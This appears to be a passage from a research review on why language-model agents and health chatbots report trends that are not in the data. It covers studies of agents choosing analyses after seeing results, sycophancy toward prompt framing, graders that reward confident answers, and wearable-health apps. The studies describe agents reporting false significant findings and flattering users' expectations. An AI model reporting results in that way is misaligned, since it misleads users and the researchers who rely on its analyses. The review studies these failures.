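Liu's agents used the same 700 months of data to pick a model and to judge it. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of this double use in randomised experiments, which websites use to test whether a new feature changes what people do.

He et al. took real records of Formula 1 drivers, classified adverts, Amazon books and beer reviewers, and randomly assigned each driver, advert, book or reviewer to "treatment" or "control". The treatment did nothing, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments, with a prompt that mentioned that the product team believed the treatment worked.

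The agents chose which past records to adjust for. Adjusting is good practice in itself, because if the treatment group happens to contain more heavy reviewers, adjusting for earlier reviewing removes some of the accidental difference. Each agent had ten rounds to propose an adjustment and see the resulting estimate, confidence interval and p-value, then chose which analysis to report.

When the agents worked on the complete data throughout, the reported 95% interval excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments overall, ranging from 9.6% to 12.5% depending on the model. The system calculated these intervals, so the false alarms came from the choice of analysis, not from exaggerated wording.

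He and colleagues describe this rate as double the 5% that such an interval should give. The agents' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already gave 7.5%, so the search added only 3 to 4 percentage points. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false alarm in 40% of experiments. But the ten analyses used the same outcomes and the same random groups, so their results were similar, and together they produced about as many false alarms as two independent tests would.

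In the other version of the experiment, the data arrived in ten batches, and the agent had to fix its adjustment before seeing each one. The system analysed each batch once, with that adjustment. The agent could then study the result and change its approach for the next batch. The final estimate combined all ten. The false alarm rate fell to 6.8% overall, with a range of 5.4% to 7.9%, about the same as with no search.

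The order matters because of what the agent can know when it chooses. Suppose that chance has put several unusually popular books in the treatment group of batch 4. An agent that has already seen batch 4 can, without meaning to, settle on the adjustment that makes this accident look most like an effect. An agent that fixed its adjustment after batch 3 cannot, because the random assignment in batch 4 had no influence on its choice. The accidents in batch 4 may push the estimate up or down, but on average they cancel:

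expected estimate for a batch, given everything seen before it = true effect in that batch

This is true of every batch, so it is also true of their combined average. It would hold even for an agent trying hard to find an effect, because the agent can only choose among adjustments whose errors it cannot yet see.

He and colleagues also checked whether the timing rule had reduced false alarms merely by leading the agents to propose better adjustments. They applied all the adjustments proposed under the rule to the complete data and reported the most significant result. False alarms went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%, which rules out that explanation. The agents had reached roughly the same rate when they searched freely, so their own choice of what to report was no safer than automatically picking the most significant analysis.

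An agent that reads health data has similar freedom. Given two months of heart rates, it can compare the last week with the one before, leave out weekends, drop a day of illness or switch from daily to overnight readings, and any of these choices may be sensible. If it tries them all and reports the version with the clearest rise, the threshold of 3.1 beats calculated earlier no longer limits false alarms to 5%. Under the timing rule, the agent would choose a method using the older readings and apply it once to the new ones. This suits an app that receives readings every day, but is less helpful to someone who pastes in two months of figures and wants an answer now, unless the agent fixes its method before looking at the recent weeks.

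Another familiar safeguard is to have the agent search one part of the data and judge its findings on the rest. This controls false alarms but wastes information. When He and colleagues used three of the ten batches only for the search, the final intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. Liu similarly applied a standard forecasting test to the 360 months that the agents had not seen. False alarms stayed at or below 5%, but the test confirmed success in only 25% to 28% of the commercial agents' datasets with the strongest predictor.

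### Letting a fixed test decide

A stricter arrangement prevents the agent from judging its own findings. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, studied agents that look for investment factors, which are rules for ranking shares by expected performance. The agent proposes a factor, and a test it cannot alter evaluates the factor only on days after the proposal.

The test works like a bet. Each candidate starts with a capital of 1, and every day the capital changes according to

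new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × that day's result)

The test fixes the stake before each day begins. The day's result is positive if the ranking matched the market and negative if it did not. If a factor has no value, its capital is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many times anyone looks. An ordinary 5% test does not keep the error rate at 5% if someone repeats it every day and stops at the first significant result. The actual threshold is higher than 20 because it also accounts for the number of candidates.

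In simulations, this test accepted no worthless factors. Three laxer procedures, modelled on common practice, accepted between 0.26 and 0.85 worthless factors per proposal, and it made no difference whether a language model or a simple script made the proposals. On ten years of Chinese share prices, the fixed test accepted about 12 factors per run that were too weak to cover their trading costs. The laxer procedures accepted 37 to 78 such factors when a language model made the proposals.

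The test took about 500 trading days to approve a genuine factor. Daily share returns are extremely noisy, and a clear change in heart rate would be detected much sooner. Even so, a test that guards against false alarms at every possible stopping point will usually be slower than one run only once, and that delay matters if the change signals an infection.

### Different analysts, same data

Even an agent that follows the rules has many reasonable analyses to choose from. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same trading records for a large American index fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent estimated how much six features of the market had changed per year, so this study, unlike most of the others here, concerns trends.

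For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from whether agents counted volume in dollars or in shares. Dollar volume rises when the share price does, even if people trade no more shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates lay within a range of 0.25 points. On one measure of market efficiency, the choice between absolute and signed values reversed the direction of the trend, with typical trends of +1.6% and −0.6% a year.

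Dollar volume and share volume can truly have different trends, so these results are not false alarms in the usual sense. An agent would be wrong, though, to report "trading is growing" without saying which one it had measured. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. It shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

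Agents still disagree when the quantity to estimate is fixed in advance. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told their agents exactly what to estimate in each of three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Over 4,946 runs, they varied the model and the framing of the task. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and encouraged others to look for supporting results. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the framing that most strongly urged a search for support than under the most sceptical one.

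Most of this shift came from the instructions to look for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, which seems to conflict with the large effect of Liu's sentence about prior research. But the two studies used different models, and Liu's sentence described findings rather than an opinion. Bertran and colleagues also made every agent report a p-value and a confidence interval, which may have limited how much a hint could affect the verdict.

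In Bertran and colleagues' study, a second AI system checked every run and rejected a third of them, for faults such as invented results or a missing measure of uncertainty. It rejected runs by agents that searched for support much more often than runs by other agents, but a gap between the two groups remained among the runs it approved. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project to train agents in hypothesis testing, also reports that current agents can make subtle errors of inference on well-defined tasks.

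Nobody knows the right answer in these datasets, so the disagreement does not show which analysts raised a false alarm. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, come closer to identifying false alarms. They gave agents opposite beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two sides reached different conclusions. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to break any link, the gap between the two sides was still two-fifths as large.

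Miao and colleagues also recorded how the gap arose. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then reported one. In the first round the two sides got almost identical results. The gap grew as the agents chose which analyses to try next, and grew again when they chose which one to report. There was little sign of this in the finished reports. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports on this and three other questions. A reader would need the full list of attempts to see the problem, because it lies in the analyses the agent left out.

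Two analyses can also appear to conflict when they don't. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey, and another to find none. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, a significant result. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per unit, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. The first agent's estimate is −0.0045 points per unit, which lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out.

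Sometimes an agent's conclusion changes even though its analysis barely does. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told two coding agents to seek findings that supported a hypothesis. The share of one agent's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its effect estimates stayed essentially the same. A reader who reran that agent's code would get the same numbers and couldn't tell from them that the instruction had determined the verdict.

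## Why a model reports change that is not there

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates why a language model invents a trend in repeated measurements. There are at least six plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. The evidence for them comes mostly from related tasks, such as searching trial data for an effect or answering factual questions. The explanations predict different errors:

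| Explanation | What it mainly predicts | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The question presupposes a change | Low threshold | False alarms that become rarer when the question is neutral |
| The noise level is missing | Poor discrimination | False alarms for people with variable readings, misses for people with steady ones |
| Training and grading reward an answer | Low threshold for any verdict | Unjustified claims of change and of stability |
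| Raters prefer confident or interesting text | Low threshold | Missing caveats, and more claims of change if change is more interesting |
| The model defers to the user | A threshold that moves with the user's view | False alarms for users who expect change, misses for those who don't |
| The training text mostly reports changes | Low threshold | False alarms even when the question is neutral |

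### Threshold or discrimination

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) created an almost pure case of a low threshold in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding".

OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant result in all 99 datasets where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and in 97 of the 99 where it had no effect on anything. A significant result from Luna was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. Its choice of which result to report was much more informative. In 87 of the 99 datasets with a real effect, Luna chose one of the four measures, out of 18, that the programme had changed, compared with about 22 expected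 from random choice. But its threshold for reporting a finding was so low that it reported one in nearly every dataset, even when there was no effect.

A model can also discriminate poorly, as Qwen3-32B did in Liu's search for predictors of investment returns. The commercial agents did much better, but differences between runs on identical data still accounted for 26% of the variance in Opus's verdicts on similar datasets and 46% in Terra's. Such random variation weakens discrimination at any threshold.

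If a model's threshold for reporting change shifts with the wording of the prompt, pooling results across prompts can also make its discrimination look poor. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 under every prompt, but one prompt produces 50% false alarms and 98% hits, and another produces 2% false alarms and 50% hits. The average rates are 26% false alarms and 74% hits, which give a d′ of 1.3.

### The question presupposes a change

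A user who asks "How has my sleep changed?" assumes that it has. A model that accepts this premise will describe the clearest difference it finds. Accepting a question's premise is usually reasonable. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) classified 100 real questions to chatbots and found false assumptions in only about 13. People often ask about their own readings after an unusual one, so the share may be higher for those questions, but this is conjecture.

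The best evidence on numerical data comes from the experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, where allowing models to answer "random" cut the average false alarm rate from 87% to 24%. The request for a compelling finding also implies that there is one. Given that request, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of null datasets and GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%. If the 18 measures were independent, reporting the best one would give a significant result in 60% of null datasets. Sol and Luna probably searched more widely, since the instructions also let them choose subgroups and regression models.

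The agents' calculations were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the finished programs on new null data, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The problem was that the agents had chosen their analyses based on the results. On smaller samples of the same data, Luna returned to its original analysis 10% of the time when that analysis looked at least as strong as before, and 0.3% when it looked weaker.

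However, the experiment didn't include a neutral request, so it can't show how much of the 54% to 98% came from the wording. Sol's rate was only 16% in Liu's experiment, where the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to find nothing, but the two tasks differed in many other ways.

A loaded request does not always lead a model to report a false effect. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model written summaries of invented studies that included p-values and confidence intervals. One prompt told it to search "deeply and persistently" for positive signals. A second model, acting as judge, found no factual misstatements in 30 replies about a study with a clear null result, although the tone had shifted in 90% of them.

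A researcher could test this explanation by giving a model the same readings with each of three questions: "How has my heart rate changed?", "Has my heart rate changed?" and "Why has my heart rate stayed so steady?" If the presupposition only shifts the model's threshold for reporting a change, hits and false alarms should both fall from the first question to the last, while d′ stays about the same.

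Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that methods that made models reject more false assumptions in factual questions generally made them reject more true ones as well. When given no source documents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false assumptions about cancer but also 67% of true ones. These results suggest that a similar trade-off is likely when a model is taught to question whether a measurement has changed, so it could dismiss a real rise in heart rate.

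### The noise level is missing

A prompt that contains only weekly averages of 60 and 65 doesn't show how much the person's readings vary, and no threshold can fully make up for that missing information.

Suppose half the users are the steady kind described earlier, whose nightly readings have a standard deviation of 3.1 beats, half are the variable kind, with a standard deviation of 6.6, and the nights are independent. A judge who knows each user's spread can set separate thresholds of 3.2 and 6.9 beats, which give 5% false alarms and catch 57% of real 5-beat changes. A judge who doesn't know the spread needs a single threshold of 5.8 beats to keep false alarms at 5% overall, and catches only 36% of those changes. Nearly all of the second judge's false alarms come from the variable users.

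Some indirect evidence suggests that telling a model how noisy the measurements are helps. When Balani and Panda made a neutral request and included the statistics, only 1 of 120 replies reached the wrong conclusion, but they did not test summaries without statistics. An anecdote from the forum LessWrong describes the mechanism well. In *outrunning your headlights*, a user complains that Claude treats a 0.001 drop in training loss, a measure of a model's error, as a discovery, but "usually notices this if it bothers to calculate p-values".

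Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Liu's agents had 700 months of data from which to calculate the noise, and they still raised too many false alarms. And a model that doesn't know the noise level could correctly answer that two averages aren't enough to tell whether anything changed. Not knowing the noise level makes a confident verdict unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one.

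An experiment could keep the averages at 60 and 65 and give the model a daily standard deviation of 3.1, one of 6.6, or none. A model that uses the standard deviation should report a change only when given 3.1. If it reports a change at both 3.1 and 6.6, it is neglecting the spread, as people often do, and supplying the standard deviation won't be enough to prevent false reports of change.

### Training and grading reward an answer

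Students guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and select language models under similar rules. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0 and an error costs a penalty, then

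expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × penalty

where p is the probability of being right. With no penalty, even a 10% chance of being right makes it worth answering. A penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t, so a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence. This matches the earlier formula for choosing a threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms. Ordinary grading in effect sets the cost of a false alarm to zero.

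The argument is mathematically sound, but it concerns facts such as birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues did not test claims about change. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and less closely afterwards. These results suggest that later training can make a model worse at estimating its own reliability, but they don't suggest that benchmark scoring is the cause.

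A reward for guessing also does not easily explain why models err towards reporting change. "Your heart rate is stable" is as much an answer as "your heart rate is rising", and a grader might mark it correct when the data contain no trend. The reward should therefore produce unjustified claims of both kinds. It would favour claims of change only if most test questions contained real changes. That seems likely for benchmarks about charts, but the idea that it causes invented trends is still conjecture.

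Balani and Panda's results show that a model can also be too sure that there is no effect. They described a study with only 24 observations, too few to say whether an effect existed. When the prompt said to search for positive signals, all 30 replies misstated this result, mostly by presenting it as convincing evidence of no effect. Under the neutral prompt, only one reply misstated it. The prompt's wording therefore mattered far more here than any fixed habit of guessing.

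A researcher could test whether grading contributes to the problem by training copies of a small model on the same data, in which half the series have no real change, and giving each copy a different penalty for wrong answers. If rewards for guessing are responsible, copies trained with higher penalties should make fewer false claims of both change and stability. Stating the penalty in the prompt of an already trained model would take less compute, but it would show only that the model can follow a scoring rule.

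### Raters prefer confident or interesting text

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly. If those people choose confident replies, the language model may learn to leave out expressions of doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this as a common source of overconfidence.

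Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on knowledge and mathematics questions in *One Bias After Another* (2026). All five scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when they began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each reward model's internal activity associated with hedging. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the preference for directness had masked, which fits a low threshold better than poor discrimination.

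These tests included no repeated measurements, and they examined reward models rather than the people whose choices trained them. A bias against hedging also may not explain invented trends, because a cautious interpretation can be worded confidently, as in "A 2-beat difference is within your normal variation". Raters would have to find that sentence duller than "your fitness is declining", and there seems to be no published test of whether they do.

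*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. This happens in ordinary conversation, but one-off ratings may not penalize overconfidence in the same way, because a rater who compares two comments on a stranger's heart rate will probably never learn which was right.

To separate a preference for confidence from a preference for news, researchers can have people and reward models compare four replies to the same data with no real trend: "Your heart rate is steady", "Your heart rate may be steady", "Your heart rate is rising" and "Your heart rate may be rising". A preference for confidence would favour both replies with "is", while a preference for news would favour both replies with "rising".

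### The model defers to the user

Researchers call excessive agreement with a user sycophancy. A user who writes "I think my new diet is working" shows which answer they would welcome, and training on human choices may reward a model for giving that answer. *PARROT* (2025) cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues, based on about 15,000 comparisons, that matching a user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about 6%. The advantage in each comparison is small, but training could amplify it.

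In Liu's experiment, the sentence about prior research strongly shifted the agents' verdicts in both directions, as we would expect if they were deferring to it. But *BASIL* (2025), which presents a method for measuring sycophancy, rightly warns that a change in the prompt may contain valid evidence, so such a shift is not necessarily deference.

Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, describes a test of whether OpenAI's Codex agent could reproduce published social science. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74%, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. If these figures are treated as rates of hits and correct rejections, d′, a measure of discrimination, falls from about 1.6 to 0.9, so Codex also seems to have become worse at telling the two kinds of finding apart. *AI Coding Agents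 Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the study behind this result, suggests that code that would not run was a major obstacle. The prompt may therefore have led Codex to accept some findings without reproducing them.

The strongest evidence against deference as a general explanation comes from newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues that gave agents opposite views on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona reported a significant increase. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona, even though GPT-6-Luna had reported significant results in 97 of 99 null datasets.

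A persona tells the model what to believe, so it doesn't quite test how the model responds to a user's preference. In a second experiment that came closer, a supposed researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked Luna to lead with its most compelling finding. The strength of the result mattered more than the client's politics. In 13 of 20 runs, Luna led with a finding unwelcome to the client, that people in countries with more immigrants gave less support to government help for the unemployed. In the original run, Luna wrote in its log that it chose this outcome because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

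Deference also varies with the subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. None of these percentages measures agreement about a user's data.

A model that doesn't deliberately defer to anyone's view can still affect users much as if it did. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The experiment measured what people learned, so it can't explain a model's false alarms, but it shows how a mistaken belief about a pattern could survive a conversation.

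A researcher could separate deference from presupposition by varying the wording of the question independently of the user's stated belief. One user would write, "I expect no change. How has my heart rate changed?" and another, "I'm sure it has gone up. Has it changed?" The second user should get more false alarms if deference is the cause, and the first should get more if presupposition is.

### The training text mostly reports changes

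People write about their heart rate when it is unusual, and newspapers report that share prices rose or fell far more often than they report that prices stayed the same. A language model is first trained to predict such text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If most comments on pairs of numbers describe a change, a model could learn to report one by default.

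This is the least tested of the six explanations. Some of the descriptions that Boileau and colleagues used for training called a highly variable series "increasing", which shows how a model could learn the habit. But those descriptions are not evidence about the text used to train commercial chatbots, and nobody seems to have counted how often that text describes change and how often it describes none.

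One sentence in the prompt can remove most false alarms, so if a model has a habit of reporting change, that habit must be easy to override. It could still be the model's default when the prompt gives no other guidance.

To test whether the mix of training examples causes false alarms, one could train two copies of a model on correct descriptions of the same kinds of series. A real change would be present in 90% of the first copy's examples and 50% of the second's. If the first copy then reported more changes in new data that contained none, when asked a neutral question, the mix would be the cause. Guthrie and Bishara's students showed this effect after only 18 practice graphs.

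Researchers would also need to check that the descriptions depend on the data. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, kept its questions the same but replaced the readings with running totals of random steps, to see which scores fell. Such totals drift, so independent noise would be better for a study of invented trends.

### Does more reasoning help?

Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, or at different levels, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions.

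Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which could be harmful with noisy readings. On claims that were partly true, where the right response was neutral, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from 26% accuracy without reasoning to about 8% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 19% to 5%. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the intermediate steps expressed uncertainty, so doubt in the reasoning did not reliably prevent a wrong answer.

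Reasoning also had mixed results in the random-number experiment. The reasoning models reported fewer false patterns under the first prompt, but o3 and o4-mini tried far more ideas, including atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes, and more of their false rules happened to fit the numbers. More reasoning can replace an obviously wrong pattern with one that fits by chance, which is harder for a reader to catch.

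The commercial agents in Liu's experiment used high reasoning settings and still raised many false alarms. Opus and Sol also ran at high effort when they were asked for a compelling finding. High effort therefore did not prevent false alarms, but neither experiment ran the same agents at low effort, so they can't show whether it made false alarms more or less common.

No published study seems to have tested how reasoning alone affects a model's judgment of noisy repeated measurements. Reasoning would probably help most when the prompt contains the daily readings and the model uses the extra steps to calculate their spread. If the prompt gives only the averages of 60 and 62, more reasoning can't recover the spread, but it might lead the model to ask for the daily readings.

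## Health apps that comment on daily readings

A health app connected to a watch has a person's daily readings, so it could calculate how much their heart rate normally varies. A chatbot can't do this when someone types in only two weekly averages. But the app can also compare dozens of measures every day and comment on them unprompted, which creates many more opportunities to report noise as a change.

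### What the products do

OpenAI announced its health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026 and opened it to adults in the United States on 23 July. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question. Two cholesterol results have to differ by about 17% to count as a change under the laboratory thresholds described earlier, so the right answer will often be that there is no evidence of a trend. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the feature can also compare a new result with earlier ones and summarise what has changed since the last appointment.

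If a user selects a chart, ChatGPT explains it without a typed question. It may also send an update when, in OpenAI's words, "a new health trend is detected" in the user's Apple Health data. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how much evidence counts as a trend, though this threshold largely determines how many of these updates will be false alarms.

Google's Health Coach runs on Gemini models. It began as a preview for some American Fitbit subscribers in October 2025, and Google (2026) announced a global release the following May. Fitbit says in *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini* that the coach "proactively identifies trends". Google suggests that users ask it "Is my fitness improving?" or "What's my resting heart rate trend in the past year?" The coach also sends a morning message about sleep and readiness, a breakdown after each workout and an evening recap.

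Google lists steps, weight, body fat, sleep stages, breathing rate, skin temperature and blood oxygen among the many measures the coach uses. On most days, none of these will have changed in any lasting way, so a coach that reports something new every morning will often be reporting noise.

### From sensor to sentence

One night's heart rate goes through several steps before it becomes a comment, and information about noise can disappear at each of them. The details differ between products, but a typical route looks like this:

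| Step | What happens | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The watch shines light into the skin and estimates the pulse | How well the watch fitted |
| Daily figure | Software reduces the night to one number, such as 62 | The spread of readings, and how long the person wore the watch |
| Transfer | The number passes from the watch's app to another app | Which device and method produced it |
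| Averaging | A program combines seven daily figures | Variation from day to day |
| Prompt | The model receives some of the figures, or a summary | Older readings, and comparisons that showed nothing |
| Comment | The model writes a sentence | Any uncertainty that was still in the prompt |

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the data tables behind a research system at Google, which is not a product. The main table has one average resting heart rate per day and no column for its error, so a figure from a night when the watch was loose looks as reliable as any other. The system can still estimate the noise from differences between days if it keeps the daily figures.

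A second table compares the user with other people of the same age and gender. This comparison can show whether a heart rate of 62 is unusual, but not whether a rise from 60 to 62 is real. The rise might move someone past many people in the ranking and still be well within their own normal variation.

Transferring readings between apps can create an apparent change. ChatGPT receives readings from WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices through Apple Health, and OpenAI warns that some of these apps' own measures may not transfer or may be calculated differently. A model that isn't told a person has switched brands could easily misreport the resulting shift in their average as a change in their health.

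Google's coach divides the work between several agents. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes a data science agent that fetches, analyses and summarises the readings, and a conversational agent that writes the reply. If the summary contains only the averages of 60 and 62, the conversational agent has no more information about the noise than a chatbot whose user typed in those two numbers.

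An unjustified comment can also influence later ones. Heydari and colleagues' system stores the insights it generates for use in later exchanges, and ChatGPT can save memories from conversations that use its health feature. A mistaken claim that someone's fitness is declining could therefore become background for a later conversation and affect the response, much as the sentence about prior research shifted the verdicts of Liu's agents.

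The apps do retain some information about noise. Patel and Thng describe how the coach answers "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" It checks that recent data are available, looks at the relevant days and compares the result with the person's baseline. The Google Health app also notifies users when any of five vital measures, including resting heart rate, falls outside their personal range.

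The width of that range strongly affects how often a healthy person's readings fall outside it. Suppose the range covers 95% of a healthy person's nights for each measure, and the five measures vary independently. At least one measure would then fall outside its range on 23% of nights, or about 83 nights a year, with nothing wrong. If the range were as wide as the control limits described earlier, that would happen on only about 5 nights a year.

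### How a research system handles the numbers

Heydari and colleagues wanted to avoid "claiming significant trends from an insufficient number of data points". Their data science agent turns a vague question, such as "Am I getting more fit?", into a written plan that names the measures, the period and any statistical test. It then writes and runs code to carry it out.

Data scientists developed a 26-item marking scheme for such plans and applied it to 141 examples. An automated grader, whose scores agreed well with the experts', then compared the agent's plans with those of an ordinary Gemini 2.0 model:

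| Part of the plan | Ordinary model | Data science agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Checking for enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |

The ordinary model already scored 81.3% on choosing and applying statistical tests, and the agent did not significantly improve on that. But the ordinary model hardly ever planned to check whether it had enough data for a test, and the agent still lost a third of the marks for that check. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

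In one of the published sample conversations, a user asks whether their daily step count has "significantly changed" over the past year. The averages for the two halves of the year are 8,037 and 8,112, and the agent correctly answers that the difference is not significant (p = 0.765). But that p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of roughly 400 steps to a rise of roughly 600, so the data don't show that the step count was stable either.

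The agent also explains that the test was appropriate because the data were normally distributed. It doesn't mention autocorrelation, which matters more with daily readings. The omission is harmless here because allowing for autocorrelation would usually make the evidence of change even weaker. In a borderline case, the same omission could produce a false alarm.

In the other conversation, the user asks whether they get more deep sleep on active days. The agent finds a correlation of 0.134, calls it very weak, and says it suggests a "slight tendency" for deep sleep to increase with steps. But it gives neither a p-value nor the number of nights. A correlation of that size would need about 210 independent nights to be significant at the 5% level, so with three months of data it could easily be chance. Only the first user had asked about significance. Two examples can't establish that the wording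 made the difference, but few people would think to use the word "significantly".

The marking scheme covers the plan, and a separate set of 173 tests covers the code. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the tests on the first attempt and 79.0% after retries. None of the paper's ten evaluations measured how often a final reply claimed a change that wasn't real.

People rated complete conversations, in which the data science agent worked with a medical agent and a coaching agent. Twenty users of wearable devices chose this system over two simpler ones 48.7% of the time, and five professionals in health coaching and digital health preferred it much more strongly. When the coaching agent was tested alone, users split evenly between it and an ordinary model, while experts preferred it 69.9% of the time. Users evidently miss faults that professionals notice, so their satisfaction is weak evidence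 that an app's comments are justified.

The extra work also makes the full system slower, averaging 205 seconds per reply against 36 for a single agent. That would hardly matter for a morning message written overnight, but it is a long wait in a conversation.

### What the evaluations reward

OpenAI evaluates its health models with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In the July announcement, OpenAI says its evaluations assess qualities including accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation. It also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had become better at explaining uncertainty. Google scores its coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, using more than a million human annotations.

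These qualities are sensible, but a false alarm could score well on most of them. "Your resting heart rate is up this week, so take it easy today" is safe, relevant, personal and apparently helpful. Only the accuracy score might reveal the error, and only if the grader compares the rise with the person's normal variation. Neither company's launch material gives a false alarm rate.

Public benchmarks have the same gap. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviews eight benchmarks that include questions about people's own health records. Many of the questions could prompt a model to claim a change, such as "How does my sleep compare to last month?" or "Is there a trend in my blood glucose data over last week?"

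Four of the eight have scoring methods that other researchers can reuse. Their criteria are accuracy, groundedness, safety, clarity, actionability, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. None specifically addresses unjustified claims of change. Accuracy could cover them if the reference answer stated that the data showed no real change, but a reference answer calculated from two monthly averages would only state which was higher. HealthBench is a partial exception because physicians write separate criteria for each conversation and could penalise a model for over-interpreting a reading, but only a small share of its conversations involve a person's own tracked data.

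Of the other four, Heydari and colleagues' evaluation comes closest, because its marking scheme deducts points when a plan ignores whether there is enough data. But it does not mark the claim that the user reads.

Questions about data quality, such as whether readings are missing or wrong, made up only 0.2% of the 27,801 examples that Mirhosseini and Sefidgar classified. These questions usually stood alone, so a model could identify a faulty reading without being tested on whether it would leave that reading out of a later comparison. The four reusable benchmarks also allow only one reply, so a model that responded to two weekly averages by asking for the daily readings would get no chance to use them.

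Some training data are required to report a change. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write sleep guidance for 1,500 Fitbit users, each with 14 to 60 days of records. Every summary had to include "the most relevant longitudinal change". Even if a user's sleep hadn't changed, their readings would still vary from week to week, and the model could present the largest difference as a change.

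Automatic checks compared the numbers in the guidance with the records, but guidance that presented a chance difference as a trend would still pass because its numbers were correct. Small models were then trained on 1,200 of these cases. Medical students gave the smallest model's guidance an average of 4.99 out of 5 for safety, although a rater could spot an invented trend only by comparing the change with the person's usual variation. The format has one useful safeguard, a follow-up section that tells people to check again over a similar number of nights instead of reacting to a single night.

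### Reports from users

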